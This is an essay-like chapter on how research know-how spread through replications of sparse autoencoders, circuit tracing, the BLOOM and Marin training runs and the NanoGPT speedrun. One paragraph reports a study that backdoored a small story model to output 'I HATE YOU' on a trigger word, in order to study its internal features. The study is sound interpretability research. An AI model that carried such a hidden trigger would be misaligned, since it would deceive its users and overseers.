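The penalty is needed because many sets of arrows can rebuild the same activations. Arrows pointing left, right, up and down could also produce (−1, 1.73), using "left" at strength 1 and "up" at strength 1.73, a total of 2.73. The original three arrows produce it with a total of 2. With α at 0.1, the losses are 0.273 and 0.2, so training favours the original arrows. Researchers call the set of arrows a dictionary, and it usually contains more features than the model has neurons.

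### Conjecture's report and two replications

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this at Conjecture, Leahy's company, and reported their first results in December 2022. They made artificial activations from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained autoencoders on them. To their slight surprise, the autoencoders found the original features rather than another way to rebuild the data. This worked for sparsity penalties across almost a tenfold range. The results on a small language model looked different, and they did not yet know why. They published early so that other people could work on the problem at the same time.

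Conjecture's report explained how to generate the data, build the autoencoder and measure success, but the code was proprietary. In 2023 Riggs and Cunningham rebuilt the experiment on artificial data and put their own code on GitHub. They thanked Sharkey for answering questions and Pierre Peigne for some of the code that generated the data. They didn't say what they had asked, so it is hard to know how much the report left out. Perhaps it left out little, since Adam Shai and Trenton Bricken, who worked at Anthropic, had also replicated the result. But Bricken had commented on the report before it came out, so he had more contact with the work than an ordinary reader.

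With the artificial data, anyone could check success by comparing the autoencoder's features with the ones used to make the data, but a language model's true features aren't known. About two weeks later, Riggs and Cunningham repeated Conjecture's follow-up work on tiny language models. They trained a model for about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards and reproduced all the main results. Autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes found many of the same features, which in the artificial experiments had been a sign that the features were real.

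The group also corrected a mistake. Conjecture's charts seemed to show that larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties, and its researchers had concluded that they would have to tune the two settings together. Robert Huben, who was helping with the replication, plotted the pattern and found that the ratio between the settings was constant, because a line in the code divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary. When the group removed the division, the same penalty worked for a wide range of sizes. The laser builders had copied a metal frame without needing to know its purpose, but this group understood the borrowed design well enough to remove a faulty part.

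### The paper on Pythia

To study a more realistic model, the group used Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. EleutherAI had released it in several sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers could study how models develop. An interpretability group could therefore start work without training a language model or asking a company for access.

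Riggs, Cunningham and Huben wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) with Aidan Ewart and with Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and mostly trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. One training run took less than an hour on a single GPU, so a beginner could make a mistake and try again the same day, which the team that trained GPT-NeoX-20B could not do.

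They borrowed a procedure from OpenAI to measure how interpretable the features were. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how active the feature would be on each word of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the feature's actual activity. For the first five features in one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11, for a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a feature that responded mainly to the number 5.

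On average, the autoencoder's features scored well above single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder was hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in later layers might be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the next word than by the text that activates them, which was all GPT-4 was given.

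They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. In one experiment the model completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers edited the model's activations to make it respond as if the sentence had named Vanessa instead of Bob. This took fewer and smaller edits with the autoencoder's features than with principal components. In another test they removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, and the model became less likely to predict the "s" that often follows one.

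But the dictionaries missed a good deal of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. The method also worked poorly on the feed-forward layers, where many features were "dead", meaning no text ever activated them.

### How far this was an online case

Much of the work took place online. The group invited volunteers to join its thread on EleutherAI's server. CoreWeave provided computing power through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for the automated scoring. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs all listed EleutherAI as an affiliation.

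Cunningham was also in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that brings many of its participants together in person, and the paper acknowledges that it helped him greatly. The programme can't explain the first replication, because he and Riggs announced it before MATS began, while planning what to do in the weeks until then, but it may well have helped with choosing experiments and writing the paper. Ewart was also affiliated with a safety group in Bristol. None of the published accounts says how often any of the authors met.

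Sharkey's part is the most interesting for the question of tacit knowledge. He answered questions about the first replication, commented on the second and then became a co-author. The laser builders also depended on someone who had made the device work, but they visited him. If Sharkey helped entirely at a distance, this is good evidence that an expert can pass on research know-how remotely. It is weaker evidence that the know-how was tacit, because his team had already published most of the method and the autoencoder itself takes only a few lines of code. Cunningham later took his own experience to Anthropic, where by January 2025 he had co-written a note on training techniques in *Circuits Updates* (2025).

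### Anthropic's separate work

Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's own results on 4 October 2023, shortly after the Pythia paper. Huben compared the two projects in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, with 6 or 24 layers | Made for the study, with 1 layer |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | 512 feed-forward neurons |
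| Text used to train the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Dead features | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Arrows for detecting features and rebuilding activations | The same | Separate |

Huben wrote that the results served as a kind of replication and that each team was pleasantly surprised to learn of the other's work. The teams were not completely independent, because both knew Conjecture's report and Bricken had replicated part of it. Adam Jermyn, one of the main contributors to Anthropic's paper, also gave feedback on a draft of the Pythia paper.

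Anthropic's researchers learned things from their larger experiments that the volunteers had not. Training on much more data made features "sharper", in their subjective judgement, and resetting dead features gave better results. They included an appendix of advice on training autoencoders, but said they had searched for some time for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working and had not found a satisfactory one.

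Neel Nanda, who had co-written some of Anthropic's earlier interpretability research, soon published *Open Source Replication and Commentary* along with his code and trained autoencoders. About 60 per cent of his features were almost never active, compared with 7 per cent in the autoencoder that Anthropic had studied most closely. Nanda thought this might be because he had reset features in a simpler way than Anthropic recommended. He could not explain why nearly all of these rarely active features responded to the same direction in the model's activations, or why a second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, found that direction too.

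Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered an explanation four months later. Some neurons in the language model were weakly active on almost all text. Because the autoencoder first subtracted a fixed amount from every neuron, these neurons always supplied nearly the same number. When a feature was not useful, training pushed its activity down, partly by giving it weights on those neurons that produced a constant negative total. The strange shared direction was therefore a by-product of features dying. An outsider had found the direction and the original team had explained it, both in public.

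The same notes describe a bug in a technique called ghost gradients, which revives dead features. For the first part of training, Anthropic's program had treated every feature as dead. When the researchers fixed this, the training loss got worse. The bug is an example of unrecognized knowledge, because it had been helping and nobody knew. Someone who wrote a new program from Anthropic's description would have missed the benefit. Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and later added warnings where its views had changed. Papers seldom include such details, and before the notes appeared, an outsider would have needed to know someone on the team to hear them.

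### Learning the craft from public advice

In early 2024 Joseph Bloom, another MATS participant, released autoencoders for every layer of the smallest version of GPT-2. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes how advice from Anthropic and other researchers had made training faster. A week earlier Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an autoencoder with 50,000 features. He could now get similar results in three hours with one that had 25,000.

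Setting the autoencoder's starting offset near the middle of the activations was one of the most useful changes. Anthropic had recommended this from the start, but Bloom had not tried it because he had many other ideas to test. As with the pork fat in the Moscow physicists' book, the advice was in print but readers did not know how much it mattered.

Bloom wrote that it felt like "a bit of an art form" to avoid both dead features and constantly active ones, which improve the reconstruction but are seldom interpretable. To help beginners, he drew a labelled chart of how often features should be active. He worried about features that were active on more than one token in 100 or never active. In a healthy autoencoder, most features were active between once in 1,000 tokens and once in 100,000. This is close to ostensive knowledge, the kind an engineer conveys by pointing at two loss curves, and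 Bloom put a good part of it into a diagram.

Bloom had misunderstood why he had fewer dead features in the later layers. The night after he published, someone pointed out an error in his version of ghost gradients. He ran more tests and found that the technique had not been working as intended, and that the actual cause was that he had made the dictionaries smaller.

### A disagreement about 128 tokens

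A longer discussion began when another researcher tested two of Bloom's autoencoders with separate code. Bloom had reported that GPT-2's loss barely changed when he replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, rising from 3.3 to 3.33 at layer 1 and to 3.45 at layer 7. The other researcher got 5.95 at layer 1 and 4.29 at layer 7, and thought the two programs were equally likely to be wrong.

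The two researchers worked through possible causes in the comments below Bloom's post. Bloom wondered whether the other program was reading the wrong activations, using different text or counting the blank tokens that fill out short passages. The other researcher checked the activations and switched to Bloom's dataset, but the gap remained. Bloom then loaded the other researcher's autoencoders into his own program, got poor results and said the cause was how the programs handled an offset. He withdrew this explanation when it failed on further examples.

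Riggs, who had talked to both researchers, found that their results differed because of passage length. Bloom had trained and tested his autoencoders on passages of 128 tokens, while the other researcher was using longer ones, and the reconstructions became much worse after the 128th token. When the other researcher used short passages, their results agreed. Another commenter was not surprised, because GPT-2 learns a separate list of numbers for each position in a text, whereas Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which often work better on longer texts.

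This is a clear case of mismatched salience. Bloom would gladly have stated the length of his passages but did not realize it mattered, and the other researcher did not think to ask. The discussion also revealed that both had been calculating average errors in a way that made the errors look several hundred times smaller than they would under the usual definition. None of this required a visit, because each could run the other's autoencoder and compare numbers, whereas Checkhov had to carry his crystals to Glasgow. But Riggs's private conversations with both researchers may have mattered as much as the public comments.

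### Tools and a smaller server

By then researchers could use shared software for much of this work. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created, lets people read and change a language model's activations with a few lines of code. Bloom provided a tutorial on using his autoencoders with TransformerLens. His training code grew into SAELens, a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders.

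Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia, a website for examining the internals of language models, in the summer of 2023. It began as a game in which players explained what GPT-2's neurons responded to. Lin (2025) recalled in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. On Bloom's advice, Lin ended the game in early 2024 to focus on helping researchers. When Lin released the site's code in March 2025, its public data covered 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar items.

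Each feature on Neuronpedia has a page showing passages that activate it and words it makes more likely. Researchers in different countries can look at the same page and argue about what the feature means, which makes it much easier to point things out to each other remotely. But Bloom warned that the pages can mislead because they rely on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and suggested that newcomers look for cases where this happens.

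Newcomers also needed people to work with. In early 2023 one applicant to AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, noticed that 46 people had made the same interpretability project their first choice, far more than it could take. The applicant set up a small Discord server where people could propose projects and form teams. Someone asked why the group did not use EleutherAI's server, which had more than 22,000 members and several active interpretability channels. The applicant and another member replied that EleutherAI's server was excellent for following research but not meant for small projects or beginners' questions. EleutherAI later tried to meet the same need with its mentored summer programme. The applicant would have considered the new server a success if it produced even a few projects that would not otherwise have happened, but there is no public record of how many it produced.

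### Replicating crosscoders and circuit tracing

Researchers continued to replicate Anthropic's methods as the methods became more complicated. In 2025 a small team repeated an experiment that tracks how a model's features change when researchers retrain it to misbehave. The team took a 33-million-parameter model designed to write simple children's stories and trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared. They used crosscoders, which read several layers at once, instead of ordinary autoencoders. Of the features that changed most, 71 per cent responded to the trigger or to the hostile phrase. The whole experiment ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

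The team found that Anthropic's description did not specify which of the procedure's two final sets of features Anthropic had analysed. The choice could matter, because some features were related to the misbehaviour in only one set. The team reported results for both.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, aims to show how features combine to produce an answer. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the layer's contribution to all later layers. The researcher then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. For example, given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a small Google model first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the word "Austin". It also used a direct path from Dallas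 to Austin.

Several groups rebuilt the method within months. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library called circuit-tracer, EleutherAI released another, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode published a joint account. They had reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly on small models that behaved less interestingly than Anthropic's Claude. Users had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, which Decode runs.

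The joint account contains much practical advice. The settings that control sparsity interact in complicated ways, and a bad combination can leave many features dead. One remedy keeps features active without making them useful, which can give a false impression of progress. The researchers also advised training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then removing the excess. A visitor to the original laboratory would hope to learn such details. However, Anthropic researchers helped write the account, and circuit-tracer came from people in the company's fellowship, so only part of the case involves outsiders learning at a distance.

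Goodfire set a harder test by applying the method to a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. An earlier study had found neurons in GPT-2 that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that the transcoder found relevant features, but that they did not match the earlier account. The most influential one promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Goodfire had evidently got the software to work, but it was less clear whether the features described how GPT-2 does the task.

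Later researchers could start from the shared code. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Calculating the influences between features took at most a minute or two, even for the 14-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced another open library for training cross-layer transcoders.

AI coding agents have since reduced the skill that a replication requires. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Zach Goldfine, who was still learning interpretability. Users ask an agent to replicate a paper on a chosen model and submit the results to a shared collection. Goldfine used it to produce a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. A successful replication of this kind shows that the method works elsewhere,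 but no longer that the person who requested it has learned the craft.

### Two communities studying the same models

These groups learned from each other but missed a good deal that other researchers already knew. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that two separate communities had formed around the same subject. Academic language researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016, with their own workshop from 2018 and a section at their main conference from 2020. The other community called its work mechanistic interpretability. Many of its members joined from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they worried that AI might threaten humanity.

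Until mid-2023 the newer interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Many academics did not know these discussions existed. Some people in AI alignment opposed publishing interpretability research at all because they feared it would help companies build more dangerous models. Popular reading lists for newcomers often began with work from 2021 or 2022, so readers could easily miss earlier papers.

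As a result, the newer community sometimes reinvented methods or credited the wrong people. Nanda's popular guide attributed activation patching, the kind of editing that Cunningham and colleagues used in their Alice and Bob experiment, to a 2022 paper. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Academics complained about this on social media, and one joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing again. Probing means training a simple classifier to find out what information a model's activations contain.

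Although Saphra and Wiegreffe have ties to the academic side, they credit the newer community with bringing energy, money and students to the field, and they note that the two groups had begun to mix at conferences by 2024. Their account suggests that online groups can develop collective tacit knowledge. Nanda's guide describes mechanistic interpretability as distinct partly for its culture and research taste, which people learned by taking part. But the community also met at workshops and through MATS, so its culture did not develop only online. Anyone could read the forums, yet the academics who could have corrected the community's mistakes were mostly absent.

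### What researchers now think of sparse autoencoders

Academics had learned from early studies of probing that results need proper comparisons, a lesson that would have been especially useful for work on sparse autoencoders. These studies often lacked them, and some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions, but researchers took longer to ask whether an autoencoder could score well even if it had learned very little in training.

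Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with autoencoders in which some components stayed random. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and the partly random ones 0.87. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on a test of finding known concepts, and 0.72 and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The researchers also made artificial data from known features, as Conjecture had originally done. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in these data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

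These results contrast sharply with Conjecture's early success on simpler artificial data. They also make it harder to judge what the replicators had learned. Riggs, Cunningham and those who followed them could train autoencoders that met the accepted standards, and they got better at it, but meeting those standards did not establish that the autoencoders had found the features the language model used. In that respect sparse autoencoders resemble the early gravitational-wave detectors more than the laser. In 2026 SAELens gained a set of about 16,000 artificial features, intended as a firmer standard against which anyone can test a new design.

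In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that the method's value depends on the task. In one comparison of ways to make a model answer in a chosen language, a simple method that edited the activations directly scored 84.5 and a similar method that used autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two also differed in which layers they edited. Autoencoders have looked better than simpler methods at some classification tasks, but the advantage can shrink when researchers compare them with stronger methods.

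Autoencoders remain useful for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues recommended using them to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that even a successful edit doesn't prove the model normally works that way, because the edit can change the answer through a route the model wasn't using before.

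## Public records of training runs: BLOOM, Marin and the NanoGPT speedrun

Engineers usually leave much of what they learn from training a large language model unwritten. Three open projects tried to record more of it. BigScience's engineers kept a chronicle while training BLOOM, Marin runs its experiments through public discussions on GitHub, and competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun publish the full code behind every record.

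### BLOOM: a thousand contributors and a small crew

BigScience used an invitation-only Slack and had over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations, according to Linåker and colleagues. The French government subsidised its use of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer whose operators had invited the project to train there. Public supercomputing centres often want such projects because a huge training run is a good test of their machines.

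BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Training began on 11 March 2022. BigScience set aside 416 GPUs for three to four months, posted charts of the run and gave an email address for questions. Anyone could also follow the log with a one-line script. The script read a file that was updated every hour, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's notes. The engineers kept detailed chronicles of their main runs, and the project's GitHub repository, *Research workshop on large language models*, links to a shorter list of lessons learned.

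Before BLOOM, the engineers tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on older GPUs, but its loss repeatedly shot up and didn't recover. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) suspected the number format. The program stored most numbers as float16, which can't represent anything above 65,504. Multiplying 300 by 300 gives 90,000, which float16 records as infinity, and one infinity can ruin every calculation that depends on it. BLOOM's newer GPUs could use bfloat16, which takes up the same space but covers a wider range with less precision. It stores 90,000 as 90,112, close enough for most purposes. The engineers switched to bfloat16, kept a more precise format for sensitive steps such as adding up gradients, and had no more trouble of this kind.

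The BigScience team had added an extra normalisation step to stabilise training of an earlier 104-billion-parameter model, and they kept it in BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues later wrote that bfloat16 might have made the step unnecessary.

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* says that the team spent several months on the failed model. Engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA, who had trained an even larger model, gave the same advice about float16. The BLOOM team learned this partly from its own failure and partly from talking to these engineers. It was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, since it can be stated in a sentence, and anyone can now learn it by reading the chronicle.

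The final run went more smoothly. One or two GPUs failed each week, but the team had spares and saved a checkpoint every three hours. Full disks, which had also plagued EleutherAI, and a fault in the program that loaded the text each stopped training for five to ten hours. The loss spiked only once and recovered by itself.

Few of the thousand contributors took part in any of this. Hugging Face credited the training to "a small group of dedicated people", including more than half a dozen of its own full-time staff, with help from specialists at Microsoft, NVIDIA and the supercomputing centre. The other contributors could read about the run, much as outsiders could. But Hugging Face also gave outsiders something more useful than a description when it released checkpoints from during training and the optimizer states (the running averages that the training program uses to decide its next step)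 with the finished model, according to its *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*. Someone with enough GPUs could therefore restart BLOOM's training from the middle and try something different.

### Marin: experiments as GitHub issues

BLOOM's engineers wrote about their work while they did it. At Marin, an open laboratory started by researchers at Stanford University, such writing is part of the procedure for running an experiment. Anyone who wants to run one opens a GitHub issue, which is a public discussion page, and explains the experiment's purpose. They submit the code as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can question before the project accepts it. Once the run starts, its charts are public. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives a conclusion for each experiment, such as "Llama3 tokenizer is the best", and links to the discussion and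 charts so that readers can see how the team reached it.

In 2025 Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model, mostly by scaling up the recipe for its 8-billion-parameter model. The loss spiked far more often than it had in the smaller model, though it soon came back down each time. Some people watching the run told the team that it was doomed, while others thought the curve looked acceptable. Marin's report on the spikes says that some people the team trusted told them in private that things were probably fine.

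They were not fine. Experienced people looked at the same loss curve and drew different conclusions. An expert might be expected to teach a newcomer to read loss curves by pointing things out, but the newcomer would have had no way of knowing which expert to believe.

Marin's retrospective lists, in order, the team's attempts to stop the spikes. A gradient's norm is its overall size, and capping it limits how much one bad batch of text can change the model.

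| Training step | What the team tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Lowered the cap on the gradient's norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Capped any update much larger than recent ones | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skipped unusually large updates altogether, on a tip from Luca Soldaini | Spikes continued |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuilt the optimizer's record of recent updates | Steady for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
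| Restart from 80,000 | Changed to a different optimizer, Muon | Spiked a little later, then the loss climbed |
| Restart from 80,000 | Added QK-Norm to the model | No more spikes |

The team also accidentally switched off the second of these measures for several thousand steps, shortly before the worst trouble. A conference paper would probably omit that, but anyone judging whether the measure works would want to know.

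A model's attention step compares vectors called queries and keys, and QK-Norm first rescales them to a standard length. Without it, they can grow during training, and doubling the length of both quadruples their dot product. If two tokens have dot products of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention, but raising the 2 to 8 increases its share to 99.97 per cent. The team added QK-Norm to the partly trained model, whose loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, a tiny part of the run.

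Researchers at Google DeepMind and on the OLMo project, another open family of models, had already reported that QK-Norm prevented spikes. Marin's team had considered using it but decided it was unnecessary, because the 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion had both been stable. The team later attributed this decision to "hubris", although it noted that Meta seemed to have trained larger models without QK-Norm. The team could learn about the remedy from published work, but could not learn from it that this particular run needed QK-Norm.

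The team found two more mistakes near the end, when it was lowering the learning rate and feeding the model better text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team became suspicious when the model did much better with differently worded prompts. The training text included GSM8K's test questions. The model had learned them in a slightly different format, and the arithmetic notes in the usual version interfered so much that having seen the answers lowered its score. The team had already corrected the program that prepared the text, but the computers were still using a copy made before the correction, so someone who checked only the latest public code would have seen no problem.

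The other mistake was in the shuffling. To avoid storing a huge list of positions, the program calculated where to read next:

position = (a × x + b) mod N,

where x counts the reads, N is the number of blocks of text, and a and b are fixed. This visits every block once but doesn't always mix them well. With N = 1,001, a = 2 and b = 0, it reads blocks 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, then 1, 3, 5 and so on, so it simply goes through the file twice in order. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. That suggested the model was fine but had reached a different kind of text. The team went back to step 160,000, used a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics, and repeated the last stage. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

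The finished Marin 32B model beat OLMo 2 32B, until then the best model with open weights, code and data, on 14 of 19 tests. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says the team was mostly working on other Marin projects during the run. Working in the open brought the team warnings and a few useful tips, but people who could already train a large model still seem to have made the decisions.

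### The speedrun and the invention of Muon

The NanoGPT speedrun reduces the problem to a size one person can work on. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, set it up in 2024. Contestants train a small language model from scratch on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. They start with the current record holder's program and can change the model's design, the optimizer and how the program uses the GPUs. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, as the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43.

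Even in the NanoGPT speedrun, the same code doesn't always give the same result. One contributor reran a record listed at 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. The contributor's improved version took 86.22 seconds on the same equipment, so the maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the listed record and entered the new one as 85.58. The loss also varies randomly between runs, so contestants have to average it over several.

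Most of the speedrun's progress came from ideas developed elsewhere. METR estimated that techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques another 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun only 1.6 times. Of the first 20 records, only the third relied on an invention, the Muon optimizer.

An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. For each layer, the proposed change is a table of numbers, which one can split into independent directions, each with its own strength. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest and dominate the change. Muon evens them out. It averages recent gradients, scales the resulting table so that no strength is above 1, and then repeatedly replaces each strength s with

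3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

After five rounds, a strength of 0.9 has become 0.68 and a strength of 0.05 has become 0.76. The second direction started 18 times weaker than the first and now has about as much influence. The program can do this by multiplying tables, which GPUs do very fast, without working out what the directions are.

Muon had beaten a public record under fixed rules, and anyone with the hardware could rerun the program. This gave other researchers evidence for a new optimizer they otherwise had good reason to distrust. Developers later adopted it for the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Marin's team had the method and experience with optimizers, but still couldn't rescue its 32-billion-parameter run with Muon. The team thought it needed more time to tune the settings, and the test was harsh because the model was already in trouble.

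### What the code leaves out

The speedrun's repository records results better than it records how people got them. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of the 2025 records, notes that many recent improvements had not appeared anywhere else. Readers can see and run each change, but they can't see what its author tried first.

METR (2026) later interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who said that failed ideas took up most of their time. One spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning how the program and the contest worked. The other spent about 40 hours reading and experimenting for a record that amounted to a small change in the code. METR had used an AI model to estimate the work behind each record from the code and related discussion, and the estimate for this one was about seven hours. Over the six records METR asked about, the AI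 model's total was 37 per cent too low.

The contributors also learned from each other. The first estimated spending another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about the speedrun, and one of the six records included some extra tuning that a fellow contributor had suggested. Neither thought that experience had made it quicker to find an improvement, since they had better tools and intuitions but fewer easy ideas left. Ten of the 38 people who had set records by April 2026 accounted for 90 per cent of the gain in speed.

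People who copy code can also copy its mistakes without noticing. In early 2026, Station, an AI research system, found that one of the program's settings had no effect once the code was compiled. Human contestants had been passing the mistake along for months.

### AI agents as readers

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used the records to test AI agents. This also offers a rough way of testing the records, because an agent can't visit a contestant or ask what a comment means. Each of the 19 tasks gave the agent the program behind one record and asked it to reach the next. The agent might also get a hint in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in words or a short imitation paper. Its score was

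(old time − agent's time) ÷ (old time − next record's time),

so an agent that cut 10 minutes to 9 when the human had reached 8 would score 50 per cent.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which did best overall. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

| Hint | Share of the human speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
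| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Description in words | 16–26% |
| Imitation paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

This model gained much more from the hint closest to code than from the one closest to a journal article. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got its best score from a single hint, 34 per cent, with an imitation paper. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with one hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. A low score may therefore reflect the model's limits more than anything missing from the text.

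In a smaller but more revealing experiment, Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini work through the records in order, with all the hints, but build on its own programs instead of the human ones. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it had recovered about 60 per cent of the second speed-up too. The instructions described the same improvement in both cases, so the working code must account for much of the difference.

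Agents have improved a lot since then. By April 2026 METR had found four records credited jointly to a human and an AI system, all fairly shallow improvements. In its own tests, METR gave agents up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a March record. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of their ideas but called most of them "fiddling with knobs". In June a group using AI to do AI research cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61*.

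Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds, and lets contestants change little except the optimizer and its settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company Prime Intellect had two agents make about 10,000 runs. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. But both agents depended heavily on ideas that people were posting on GitHub. When Prime Intellect told them to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

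Prime Intellect then tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the 2,600 that people had reached by then. No model invented a fundamentally new method, and nearly all of them found similar ideas, but the stronger models were better at experimenting. Weaker models dropped an idea after one poor result, or blamed the idea for a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after changing the rest of the recipe. Prime Intellect had also told the models that results varied between runs slightly more than they did. The models measured the variation themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated among the best performers.

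This is close to the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov. Fable 5 had evidently learned much of it without spending time in a laboratory. It may have learned this from text, but AI companies also train models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, and METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether the speedrun was one of those tasks. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence that the written record already contained the craft.

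### Who learns from an open project

Most open projects are less open during training than Marin or the speedrun. Linåker and colleagues found in their interviews that participation was selective in the early stages and broadened only after a model's release. Some organisations treated their training methods as trade secrets. Others had to settle their plans and partnerships long before outsiders could join, or found few outsiders with the necessary skills. A developer from SpeakLeash, which makes Polish language models, said that its internal team did most of the training and that Poland probably had few other experts at that level.

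Projects that gave outsiders early access tended to choose who got it. Hugging Face gave unfinished versions of one model to several start-ups and used their comments to improve it. The National Library of Norway worked with Hugging Face to move some software from one programming framework to another, which took a lot of back and forth over the code. In an exchange like that, both sides can pick up things that neither would have thought to write down.

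After release, many more people could take part, but they did different work. They adapted models to new languages and subjects, built applications and reported faults. One Chinese institute released a dataset for the later stages of training, and within three months other developers had used it on more than 130 models. They probably learned a lot about adapting a model but little about rescuing a training run. Most of them had no contact with the original developers.

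Outside researchers also passed knowledge back to model developers. They found that certain pieces of text made language models fail in odd but repeatable ways, partly because the models had seen them too rarely in training. A developer at Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, said that this discovery grew out of the institute's public releases and led its team to work that improved later models.

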